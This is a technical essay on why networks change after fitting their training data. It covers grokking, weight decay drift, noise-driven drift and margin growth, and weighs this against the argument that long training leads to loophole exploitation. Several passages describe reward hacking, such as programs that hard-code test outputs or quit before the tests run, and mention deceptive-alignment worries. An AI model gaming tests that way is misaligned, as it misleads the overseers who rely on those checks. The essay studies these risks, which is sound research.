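# Drift after convergence: regularization versus continued pressure from the training objective

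## Grokking, regularization and the worry about loopholes

Grokking is a rise in a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples long after its accuracy on the training examples has reached 100 percent. Researchers first described it in small networks trained on arithmetic. People now cite it in arguments about AI safety because it shows that a network can change a great deal after it seems to have finished learning. The worry is that enough training may therefore lead a system to exploit whatever loophole its objective contains. Whether grokking supports this worry depends on what causes the late change.

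### Loss, accuracy and weight decay

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with fixed arithmetic rules that use them to turn an input into an output. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how badly the network does on the training examples. If the network assigns a probability to each possible answer, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right one. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.51, and a probability of 0.99 gives about 0.01. *Gradient descent* calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Where the loss is nearly flat, the gradient is nearly zero and barely moves the weights.

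Accuracy, the share of examples on which the right answer has the highest probability, is a cruder measure. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the loss but usually leaves accuracy unchanged. Training accuracy can therefore saturate (stop improving) while training loss still falls. People often confuse the two. *Grokking (ML)*, a definition page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI-safety debate takes place, describes grokking as happening after "perfect loss" on the training set, although the experiments measured perfect accuracy.

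Experimenters also measure *test accuracy*, the network's accuracy on examples they held back from training. A network that has only memorized its training examples can have perfect training accuracy and do little better than chance on the test.

The *primary objective* is the loss or reward that expresses the task. Most training recipes combine it with a *regularizer*, a term or feature of training that pushes training toward some solutions over others regardless of how well they do the task. The regularizer that matters most for grokking is *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. It favours weight settings with a smaller *norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), even among settings that fit the training data equally well.

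### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 90 plus 10 is 3 modulo 97. The team represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so filling in the missing entries was like solving a Sudoku. When they trained a network on half of the division table, its training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and approached 100 percent only near step one million. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team, at OpenAI, had trained a network that long by accident. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who used "to grok" to mean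 understanding something so completely that one becomes part of it.

Power and colleagues also varied the training recipe. Weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the other changes. Their million-step run, however, used no weight decay.

A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and weight decay that shrank every weight by 0.1 percent at each step. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent while test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. The finished network represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines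 the two rotations, and computes the sum from the result.

Knowing this algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it earlier in training. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorized. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation mechanism grew alongside the memorized answers, although training loss and test loss both stayed flat. From then until epoch 14,000, weight decay removed the memorized answers and test accuracy jumped. The sum of squared weights fell while the mechanism formed and fell more sharply during this last phase. Without weight decay or some other regularizer, their networks did not grok.

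Later work has mostly strengthened the link between regularization and grokking. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, reproduced the pattern on addition modulo 97, where training accuracy reached 100 percent by step 1,000 and test accuracy reached 99 percent by step 33,000. They call weight decay "the dominant control parameter" and found that too little or too much of it prevented grokking. However, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports grokking without any regularizer once a rounding problem in the computation is fixed. The effect also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found a similar delay for five grammatical phenomena as a language model learned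 to predict ordinary text.

### Rewards and exploits

The worry about loopholes mostly concerns *reinforcement learning*, which needs no list of correct answers. The system in training, called the *policy*, produces outputs, and a program, a person or another model gives each output a score, called the *reward*. Training then makes outputs that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. Suppose a language model writes eight programs for one problem, and two pass the tests and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the update favours the two that passed. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the update favours none of them. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that learning stalls in this way when a model never produces a correct solution.

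*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) and *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) use "grokking" in a different sense, to mean a sharp rise in reward after a long stretch near zero. The primary objective still has plenty of room to improve when that rise begins. Only the older sense, from the arithmetic experiments, bears on what happens after convergence, because training accuracy in those experiments had already reached its maximum.

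A reward is a measurable proxy for what the designers want. The *intended policy* is the behaviour they wanted the reward to produce, and an *exploit* is behaviour that earns the reward in a way they did not intend. The problem is commonly called reward hacking, which *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) defines as exploiting loopholes in a proxy reward instead of solving the underlying task.

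When a model earns reward for writing programs that pass a set of tests, the intended policy is to write programs that solve the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes two exploits in such a setting. The program can recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs directly, or it can shut itself down before any test has run. The experiment used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong answers in their tests, so a correct program would fail and the model needed an exploit to score. When the tests are accurate, a correct program also passes, so the exploit earns no more reward than the intended policy.

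### The argument from long training

The worry can take the form of a short argument:

1. The training objective has high-scoring solutions that its designers did not intend.
2. Long training moves a network far from the solutions it finds early.
3. So long training tends to reach the unintended high-scoring solutions.

Few people dispute that such solutions exist. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that they cause trouble even when nobody is attacking the system. In one of its examples, Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations reached low numbers by eating more of their own eggs and larvae, rather than through the restraint one might have hoped for. The essay also imagines an AI programmer whose designers penalize security flaws. If it writes a flaw they cannot detect, it still gets the full reward, so training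 reinforces writing undetectable flaws. A companion piece, *Where does adversarial pressure come from*, considers a sceptic's question about why anyone should expect pressure on safety measures if the system has no bad intentions. The piece answers that a learning system exists to find out what is true, so it may discover that one of its designers' assumptions is false.

Some writers cite grokking to support the claim that long training replaces a network's early solutions. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* the AI-safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks whether a network's final form depends on the route training took or whether all routes end in the same simple solution. His leading example for the latter is grokking, in which a network "just learns a bunch of random stuff" for a long time and in the end arrives at the exact algorithm whatever happened before. *Path dependence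 in ML inductive biases* points out that if "grokking-like phase transitions" wipe out early circuits, a safety check halfway through training reveals little about the finished model. It stays mostly agnostic about whether training works like that. Mikhail Samin goes further in *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, where he suggests that gradient descent may be good at reaching distant optimal regions whatever path it takes. He cites grokking as the basis for this in a footnote and concedes that it is unclear how general the lesson is.

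Stopping training early might not prevent these changes. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* cites speculation by Nanda and a co-author that grokking happens all the time, and that a large model's smooth loss curve is the sum of many small grokking episodes. If so, a large model could undergo such changes even while its loss is first falling.

These writers are mainly concerned with the goals a system might develop, and Samin explicitly sets reward hacking aside. But the loophole argument depends on the same claim they draw from grokking. The evidence for that claim is weaker than Hubinger's word "overdetermined" suggests. When Manir and Rupa trained the same two-layer network from five random starts, three runs grokked by step 34,000, one took 212,000 steps, and one had not grokked when training ended at step 400,000. A four-layer version without stabilizing features failed in all five runs.

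Ajeya Cotra defends the final step, from "far" to "toward the loopholes", in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She puts the burden of proof on the optimists. If training rewards a model for approaching red objects, someone who expects it to approach purple ones instead should be able to predict this in advance and then demonstrate it. On this view, anyone who expects a powerful model to pass up available reward is claiming to know where gradient descent falls short.

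Experiments partly support this. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems with known loopholes and found that a policy that hacked very little at the start could discover an exploit and rapidly amplify it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), where a judge model supplied the only reward, a loophole the experimenters had planted began to spread at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 samples of it. But hacking does not depend only on the length of training. By reordering the same problems, Deng and colleagues were able to make training run 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over. In both studies, the exploit also spread because it earned reward, whereas something else drove the change in the arithmetic networks.

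### The objection: low norm is not high reward

Grokking shows movement toward lower weight norm, but the loophole argument requires movement toward higher reward. The network that memorizes and the network that has learned to add both have 100 percent training accuracy, so the late change doesn't improve training accuracy. Liu and colleagues find that, plotted against weight norm, training loss looks like an L and test loss like a U. Along the flat part of the L, training loss is nearly the same for networks whose test results differ widely, so weight decay can determine which of them training reaches. But weight decay doesn't depend on reward, so it would move a policy toward an exploit only if the exploit could be implemented with smaller weights.

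One of Hubinger's audience members had checked with someone who studies grokking and reported that the effect disappears without weight decay. Hubinger agreed that the effect came mostly from weight decay, and suggested that without it the gradient after convergence may be too small to do anything. He still counted grokking as evidence that training favours simple solutions, which is a reasonable reading but a different claim from saying that training keeps pushing the model towards a better score.

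Samin's account of the mechanism gives the primary objective a larger role. In it, the gradient points partly toward the general solution from the start and keeps building it after training accuracy has saturated. Nanda and colleagues also found that the mechanism grows long before test accuracy rises. However, they found that the squared weights fell as it grew while training loss stayed flat, and they concluded that weight decay was the likely cause. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the runs without it also grok, and a training loss above zero can still push the weights somewhat.

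The late change in these experiments was also an improvement, because it removed a table of memorized answers and left the algorithm that the experimenters had hoped for. A preference for simple solutions might likewise discourage a program that recognizes test inputs and returns stored outputs, since that program is also a table of memorized answers. But the same preference might favour quitting before the tests run, which is one short trick that works for every problem.

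Does the worry about loopholes apply only when there is *slack*, meaning training reward that the current policy could still gain? And when is an exploit also the simpler solution, so that a regularizer would favour it even with no reward left to gain?

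## How weight decay moves a network that already fits its data

Both questions depend on what weight decay does to a network once the training loss can barely fall any further. The answer is clearest for networks trained on the *squared loss*, the squared difference between the network's output and the correct value. The squared loss can reach exactly zero, whereas the logarithmic loss used in most grokking experiments only approaches zero.

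Large networks usually have many more weights than training examples, so many different weight settings can fit the examples perfectly. These settings make up the *zero-loss set*, which is often a continuous surface. The weights can move far along this surface without changing the network's outputs on the training data. The loss gradient is zero everywhere on the surface, so something else must cause this movement.

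### A fast phase and a slow phase

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analysed *gradient flow*, an idealized form of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights move continuously. Write w for the list of all the weights, F(w) for the training loss and λ for the strength of the weight decay. The velocity of the weights is then

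w′ = −∇F(w) − λw.

The term −∇F(w) points in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and −λw points from the current weights toward zero. The same equation describes gradient flow on the penalized loss F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, so in this setting weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared norm.

Boursier and colleagues proved that, as λ becomes very small, the network initially moves almost exactly as it would without weight decay, because the loss gradient is far larger than λw. It soon gets close to a perfect fit, and which perfect fit it reaches depends on its initial weights.

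Close to the zero-loss set, the loss gradient becomes as small as the weight decay term λw, which pulls the weights toward zero. When this pull moves the weights off the set, the loss gradient grows and pushes them back, but it does not oppose the part of the pull that runs along the set. The weights therefore move along the set in whichever direction reduces their norm fastest. Their speed is proportional to λ, so this slow phase takes a time of order 1/λ. Halving λ doubles the time but hardly changes the path.

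Very weak weight decay therefore still has its full effect if training lasts long enough. Without decay, the network stays at the first perfect fit it reaches, but given unlimited time, even an arbitrarily small amount of decay moves it to a different perfect fit with a smaller norm.

Musat (2025) independently reached much the same result in *The Geometry of Grokking* and proved that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the weights approach it, so the loss can hold the weights on this set without moving them along it. Musat also trained small two-layer networks on modular addition with squared loss and compared each weight update with the direction the theory predicts. The two agreed best while the networks were grokking.

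A simulation by Musat isolates the effect further. At every step, the simulation set the second layer of a network to the values that fit the training data perfectly, and moved only the first layer, in the direction that lowered the total norm. Training loss was exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for about 500 steps, but it was perfect by about step 2,000. The first layer had also arranged the numbers in circles, as trained networks do. Lower training loss therefore can't explain the late change in this simulation. The simulation relies on an approximation, since in real training the second layer takes time to adjust.

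### Where the theorem applies

The theorem of Boursier and colleagues assumes that the loss is a smooth function of the weights, that the zero-loss set is a smooth surface near the places the network visits, and that the loss curves upward in every direction that leads off this surface. Many networks don't have a smooth loss because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Boursier and colleagues still saw the same two phases when they trained a network with 100 ReLU units on ten data points.

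A more serious restriction is that the weights must stay bounded when the network trains without weight decay. This excludes classification problems in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without bound and never reaches zero. Most of the well-known grokking experiments are of this kind. The theorem is still a good guide to what weight decay does in those experiments, but its proof doesn't cover them.

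The theorem also does not guarantee that the final network has the smallest norm of any that fits the data. The slow phase ends where no small move within the zero-loss set reduces the norm, and this may be only a local minimum. A perfect fit with a much smaller norm might exist on a separate part of the zero-loss set, and a network under very weak decay could not cross to it. The result therefore gives limited support to Samin's suggestion that gradient descent can reach distant optimal regions whatever path it takes. Weight decay can move a network far, but along a continuous path that depends on where the network first fitted the data.

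Boursier and colleagues add that their result alone does not imply that test loss will improve. It concerns the training loss and the norm, and assumes nothing about how the training examples relate to new ones. To explain grokking, they also need the separate observation that a lower norm often goes with better performance on new examples.

### A network with three weights

An example from Musat is small enough to work through by hand. The network takes three numbers, multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results. Its designers want it to learn ordinary addition, for which the weights should be (1, 1, 1). They give it a single training example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The network gets this example right whenever

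w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3,

so the zero-loss set is a flat plane.

Suppose the network first fits the example with the weights (3, 0, 0), whose squared norm is 9. It gives the right answer for 1 + 1 + 1, but it does so by tripling the first number and ignoring the others, so for 2 + 5 + 1 it outputs 6 instead of 8.

We can split these weights into two parts:

(3, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1) + (2, −1, −1).

The numbers in (2, −1, −1) add up to zero, so this part doesn't affect the network's output on the training example. The loss gradient always points along (1, 1, 1), so it never changes this part. Only weight decay changes it, shrinking it in proportion to its size. After time t, this part is e^(−λt) times (2, −1, −1), and the squared norm of the whole network is about 3 + 6e^(−2λt).

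With λ = 0.001, half of the unwanted part has gone after about 690 time units, when the weights are close to (2, 0.5, 0.5) and the squared norm is 4.5. After about 4,600 time units only 1 percent is left, the weights are close to (1, 1, 1) and the squared norm is close to 3. The network now adds almost correctly. One time unit corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent, where η is the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step. At η = 0.01, the whole process takes about 460,000 steps. (Musat writes the penalty as λ‖w‖² without the factor of one half, so the same λ would act twice as fast.)

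Fitting is almost immediate by comparison. If the three weights don't add up to 3, the squared loss shrinks the error by 99 percent in less than one time unit. This difference in speed produces the long flat stretch in a grokking curve.

The drift is not necessarily an improvement. If the designers had wanted the network to triple the first number, the training example would have been the same, but (3, 0, 0) would have been correct. Weight decay would then have moved the network from the correct rule to a wrong one at the same speed.

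### Filling in a matrix

Weight decay spreads the work evenly over all the weights in the three-weight network, but in other networks it can concentrate the work instead. Boursier and colleagues tested this on *matrix completion*, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table. They generated a 20×20 table of *rank* 3, meaning it is the sum of three simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. They showed the network a random half of the entries.

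The network's guess was the product of two smaller tables, U and V, with 400 weights in total. The guess could contain up to ten patterns, many more than necessary, and it had to match only about 200 entries, so infinitely many settings of the weights would fit them. The researchers used λ = 0.001 and tracked the *singular values* of the guess, which measure how strong each of its patterns is.

The network fitted the visible entries by about time 1, but its estimate used large amounts of every available pattern and was badly wrong about the hidden entries. From about time 100, all but three singular values began to shrink toward zero. By about time 10,000, the remaining three had approached the true values, and the network had recovered the hidden half of the table. The training loss stayed close to zero throughout this change.

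To build a pattern of strength s, the network needs two factors, one from U and one from V, whose product is s. The sum of their squares is smallest when both equal the square root of s, and half that sum is then exactly s. Weight decay on U and V therefore penalizes the sum of the singular values of their product. This penalty pushes equally on every pattern, so weak ones can disappear completely, whereas a penalty on the squared singular values would push hard on strong patterns and hardly at all on weak ones. What a low norm favours thus depends on how the network is built, and it may or may not be desirable.

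This experiment goes somewhat beyond the theorem. The zero-loss set can stop being a smooth surface at tables of low rank, so the proof covers the drift toward them but not the arrival. Boursier and colleagues describe that last step as an open problem.

### How much loss weight decay can cost

Weight decay can also make the fit slightly worse, because the penalized loss counts a smaller norm as a gain. A short calculation limits the damage. Let w* be the weights with the lowest possible value of F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², and let v be any other weights. By definition,

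F(w*) + (λ/2)‖w*‖² ≤ F(v) + (λ/2)‖v‖².

Moving the norm terms to the right gives

F(w*) − F(v) ≤ (λ/2)(‖v‖² − ‖w*‖²).

The left side is how much higher the training loss is at w* than at v. It can't exceed λ/2 times the reduction in squared norm.

Suppose v fits the training data perfectly and has a squared norm of 1,000, while w* has a squared norm of 400. With λ = 0.0001, the training loss at w* is at most 0.00005 × 600 = 0.03. This limit holds for any loss function. For logarithmic loss, an average of 0.03 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.97 on the right answer. With λ = 0.01, the limit rises to 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05 and guarantees almost nothing. The limit is useful only when λ times the reduction in squared norm is small.

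For the three-weight network, the inequality allows a loss of up to about 0.003 when v is (3, 0, 0). The actual loss at w* is far smaller, about 0.00000025, because the final weights add up to 2.9995 instead of 3.

If v has a smaller norm than w*, the right side of the inequality is negative, so w* must also have a lower training loss than v, by at least the absolute value of the right side. With λ = 0.0001, an extra 600 of squared norm has to lower the loss by at least 0.03. A mechanism that adds norm but no longer helps with any training example does not meet this requirement. Neither do memorized answers once a general rule supplies them.

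The calculation so far covers only the best possible weights, which training may never reach. The same limit applies during training because gradient flow never raises the penalized loss. If a network starts the slow phase at a perfect fit v, its training loss at any later time is at most λ/2 times the drop in its squared norm since then. Musat uses a version of this argument to prove that the network stays close to the zero-loss set. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove that the penalized loss also falls under ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, for a broad class of networks and a small enough learning rate.

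If a network already has the lowest possible training loss, weight decay can only leave that loss unchanged or raise it slightly.

Language models are usually trained with AdamW, for which the inequality doesn't hold exactly. At each step, AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. It applies weight decay separately, by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ. A weight stops moving when the decay balances the rescaled gradient, which amounts to a penalty whose strength is λ times the typical gradient size for that weight. With λ = 0.1, the effective penalty strength is 0.001 for a weight whose gradients are typically around 0.01, and 0.00001 for one whose gradients are around 0.0001. These strengths differ between weights and change during training, so the calculation can't be applied to a single penalized loss.

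Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* that AdamW's rescaling keeps steps at roughly their usual size even when the gradient is tiny and mostly noise. These steps keep adding to the norm while weight decay reduces it, so the norm levels off at a value above zero that depends on the learning rate and λ. The network still generally drifts slowly toward lower norm under AdamW, but the precise tradeoff between loss and norm no longer holds.

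### Drift from noisy gradients

Noise can also move a network across its zero-loss set. In practice, training uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes the gradient at each step from only a few randomly chosen examples, so the gradient fluctuates from step to step. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, worked out where these fluctuations take a network in the long run.

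A made-up loss with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism:

F(x, y) = ½(1 + y²)x².

The loss is zero whenever x is zero, whatever the value of y. It forms a valley whose floor is the line x = 0 and whose walls are steeper where y is further from zero. The gradient is zero on the floor, but noise keeps pushing x slightly to one side or the other. Away from the floor, gradient descent pushes y toward zero with a strength proportional to x². The displacements in x average out to zero, but x² is positive on both sides, so on average the noise moves y steadily toward zero, where the walls are gentlest.

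The effect is very small. The average of x² and the size of each step are both proportional to the learning rate η, so y moves by an amount of order η² per step. At that rate, y takes on the order of 1/η² steps to move noticeably, which is about 10,000 steps at η = 0.01 and a million at η = 0.001.

Li and colleagues proved a general version of this for very small learning rates. Their clearest result is for *label noise*, a small random error that the experimenter adds to the correct answer at every step. The network then drifts along the zero-loss set toward flat regions, in the direction that most quickly reduces the total curvature of the loss. Ordinary sampling noise would not have this lasting effect under squared loss, because every example has a zero gradient at a perfect fit, so the choice of examples makes no difference.

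Label noise can also push a network toward low-norm weights, as weight decay does. Li and colleagues considered a linear model with d inputs, of which only κ affect the answer, and wrote each coefficient as u² − v². Starting from large weights, gradient descent needs a number of examples proportional to d to learn the rule without label noise, but proportional to κ log d with it. If 5 out of 10,000 inputs matter, that is roughly 10,000 examples without noise and 46 with it, ignoring constant factors. When the inputs are all +1 or −1, the total curvature in this model is exactly four times the squared norm of the weights, so drifting toward flatness is the same as drifting toward low norm.

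In this model, persistent noise acts as the regularizer and achieves the same result as weight decay without an explicit penalty. This qualifies a remark by Boursier and colleagues, who write that, as far as they know, grokking can't occur in regression (predicting numbers instead of categories) without weight decay.

### What sets the length of the delay

In the three-weight network, each step of gradient descent multiplies the unwanted part of the weights by 1 − ηλ. To shrink it from size a to size ε therefore takes about

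(1/(ηλ)) × ln(a/ε) steps.

Doubling the learning rate or the weight decay halves the delay. The starting size matters much less, because it only enters through a logarithm.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, extended this formula to training with momentum, in which each step also carries over a fraction β of the previous one. If weight decay is part of the gradient, momentum accumulates it and makes it 1/(1 − β) times as strong, so the delay is (1 − β)/(ηλ) times the logarithm. If the optimizer applies decay separately, as AdamW does, momentum doesn't amplify it and the factor stays at 1/(ηλ). At β = 0.9, separate decay makes the delay ten times as long for the same λ. Kim tested a linear model with β = 0.95 and measured a difference of about twentyfold, as the formula predicts. The analysis doesn't cover AdamW's rescaling of gradients.

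Kim also separates two kinds of weight changes that leave the training predictions unchanged. Some affect predictions on new inputs, like the (2, −1, −1) part of the three-weight network. Others affect no predictions at all, for example when two weights multiply the same input and one grows by exactly as much as the other shrinks. Both kinds of surplus decay at the same rate, but only the first can produce grokking. In the linear model, Kim enlarged the first kind of surplus after the network had fitted its data. This changed no training predictions, and enlarging the surplus tenfold delayed the end of the process by about 1,100 steps, in line with the logarithm. Kim's analysis confirms that the drift can also increase test loss, depending on how the true rule relates to the training data.

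To test the formula on a real grokking task, Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17. Training accuracy reached 100 percent after about 400 steps, and test accuracy passed 90 percent after about 10,500. Kim tried 27 combinations of learning rate (η), weight decay (λ) and momentum (β). In the runs that reached 90 percent test accuracy, the number of steps needed was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). All 27 runs used the same starting weights and training examples, so they show little about how the delay varies by chance. The theory was less accurate about what happens inside the network. The part of the weights that should have produced the late improvement shrank several times more slowly than the test loss, which Kim attributes to the network still learning new features as it drifted.

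Truong and colleagues studied the delay under AdamW, mostly in one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. They found that the squared norm falls roughly exponentially after the network has fitted its data, and that test accuracy jumps when the squared norm reaches a certain threshold. The delay is then approximately

ln(V₁/V₂) / (2κηλ),

where V₁ is the squared norm when training accuracy reaches 99 percent and V₂ is the threshold. The factor κ (unrelated to the κ above) corrects for AdamW. They had to measure it, and for their one-layer transformers it was about 0.24, so the norm fell about four times more slowly than under plain gradient descent. Take a network whose squared norm starts at 11,900 and has to fall to 2,500. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the formula gives a delay of about 3,200 steps.

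Truong and colleagues fitted κ and the threshold to a single combination of settings, then predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7 percent, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Delays vary by about 20 percent between runs that differ only in their random start, so the formula could hardly do better. Its average error was much higher, 67 percent, for addition modulo 53, the smallest modulus they tried.

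Truong and colleagues also tried a task in which the network has no surplus norm to lose. In *sparse parity*, the network must determine whether the number of ones among a few relevant inputs is odd or even. The networks had a larger norm at the end of training than when they first fitted the data, and training and test accuracy both reached 99 percent within 100 steps, with no delay. This fits the theory, but they ran only three networks on one version of the task. Wang and colleagues prove a compatible result, that delayed generalization can occur when a network fits its data quickly and then stays near the perfect fits for long enough, provided that the architecture and the data meet certain conditions.

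In the most direct test of cause and effect, Truong and colleagues waited until a network had fitted its data, then either held its norm constant or switched off weight decay. None of these six networks grokked, while all three that trained without interruption did. But a falling norm isn't enough, because shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the direction of the weight vector unchanged. When the team cut all weights by 10 percent, the delay before grokking hardly changed, although with three runs they could only rule out a change of more than about 30 percent. The weight vector had turned by about 47 degrees by the time test accuracy jumped in the networks that grokked, but it turned by only 10 to 13 degrees in the six that didn't. After the team switched off weight decay, only the gradient of the training loss could move the weights, and the norm began to grow.

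## How the training loss keeps pushing after accuracy reaches 100 percent

The training loss could still change the weights of Truong and colleagues' networks after accuracy reached 100 percent, because even giving the right answer a probability of 99 percent leaves some loss. Researchers disagree about whether this remaining pressure can produce grokking on its own.

### Saturation of accuracy, loss and gradient

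Training accuracy, training loss and the gradient can saturate at very different times. Accuracy saturates when the model ranks the correct answer first for every training example. The loss saturates when it has practically stopped falling, and the gradient saturates when it has become too small to move the weights. How small that is depends on the optimizer and the computer's numerical precision.

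A classifier with two classes shows the difference. It gives each class a score, and the *margin* m is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The *softmax* function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the right class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The usual logarithmic loss, also known as *cross-entropy*, is then

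ln(1 + e^(−m)).

The same formula holds for any number of classes if the margin compares the right answer with all the wrong ones together, which is how *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) defines the margin.

| Margin | Probability of the right class | Loss | Size of the gradient with respect to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
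| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 17 | 0.99999996 | 0.00000004 | 0.00000004 |

The classifier is right in every row, but scaling up its scores always lowers the loss a little more. For example, doubling scores of 5 and 0 changes no decision, but it raises the margin from 5 to 10 and cuts the loss by a factor of about 148.

The gradient shrinks as fast as the loss does. If gradient flow acted directly on the margin, the margin would grow roughly like the logarithm of the training time, and a margin of 10 would take about 145 times as long to reach as a margin of 5. With plain gradient descent, the weights would soon seem to stop changing.

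Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, also rescales gradients, so its steps shrink only when the gradients fall below ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, Barron and colleagues calculate that this happens at a margin of about 18.4, the natural logarithm of 1/ε. A loss curve can therefore look flat at a margin of 10 while Adam still takes nearly full-sized steps. When they trained networks on addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the margins levelled off near the values predicted for different choices of ε, but without weight decay they kept rising.

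The squared loss doesn't reward larger scores in this way. If the target is 1, an output of 2 is as bad as an output of 0.

### The largest margin for a given norm

Besides scaling up the outputs, training can lower cross-entropy by turning the weight vector toward a direction that gives larger margins at the same norm.

A made-up classifier has two weights and is trained on two examples, with a margin of w₁ on the first and w₂ on the second. At weights (4, 3), the norm is 5 and the total loss is 0.067. With both weights at 3.54, the norm is still 5 but the total loss falls to 0.057. At (4, 3), the second example has the smaller margin and contributes most of the loss, so the gradient is larger for w₂ (0.047 in magnitude) than for w₁ (0.018).

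Under gradient flow, w₂ therefore catches up with w₁. By the time both weights are close to 10, they differ by less than 0.002. The norm has risen from 5 to about 14, and the weight vector points almost exactly along (1, 1). For any given norm, that direction maximizes the smallest margin.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2020 that something similar happens in many deeper networks. Their result applies to *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of c. One example is a network of ReLU units without added constants, where the power is the number of layers. As *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* summarizes the result, the weights of such a network converge to a fixed direction, and training keeps increasing the margin relative to the norm even after accuracy reaches 100 percent. This doesn't guarantee that the network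 finds the largest possible margin.

Maximizing the margin at a fixed norm gives the same direction as minimizing the norm at a fixed margin. The training loss and weight decay therefore have opposite effects on the length of the weight vector but can favor the same direction. In the two-weight example, weight decay would also make the weights equal, but it would stop them from growing forever. Boursier and colleagues accept that this built-in bias of gradient descent lets classifiers grok without weight decay.

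We therefore can't tell from a late change in a classifier which of the two forces caused it. A rising norm doesn't identify the cause either, because the norm can rise while the norm needed per unit of margin falls. The training loss could be building the general solution, as Samin suggested. Even then, it pushes toward greater confidence in the same training answers, because no other answers would give a lower loss.

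### How rounding errors stop the push

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without a regularizer, though they should have if the training loss alone can produce grokking. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, by Lucas Prieto and three colleagues, traces such failures to the way computers round numbers. Prieto's team trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113 and other standard grokking tasks, mostly with AdamW and zero weight decay.

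In these experiments, soon after training accuracy reached 100 percent, the updates began to line up with the direction that multiplies all the outputs by a constant. In the output layers, the cosine similarity rose as high as 0.9, where 1 would mean the two directions were identical. Most of the movement therefore made the network more confident without changing any prediction.

As the outputs grow, the softmax has to add very unequal numbers. It usually computes 1 + e^(−m), where m is the margin and e^(−m) stands for all the wrong answers. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so once the margin passes 16.6, e^(−m) falls below about 0.00000006 and the sum rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss and the gradient for the right answer then both become zero, although the true gradient is still slightly above zero and Adam could have made a normal step from it.

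Prieto and colleagues tested whether this rounding stops grokking. With fairly large training sets and no weight decay, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when the rounding errors set in. Switching the softmax to 64-bit arithmetic delayed this. When they trained on only 40 percent of the possible pairs, the errors came before test accuracy had improved at all, which looks like an ordinary failure to grok. They also set the gradients for the right answers to zero from epoch 6,000 in a network that was partway through generalizing, and its progress stopped in much the same way.

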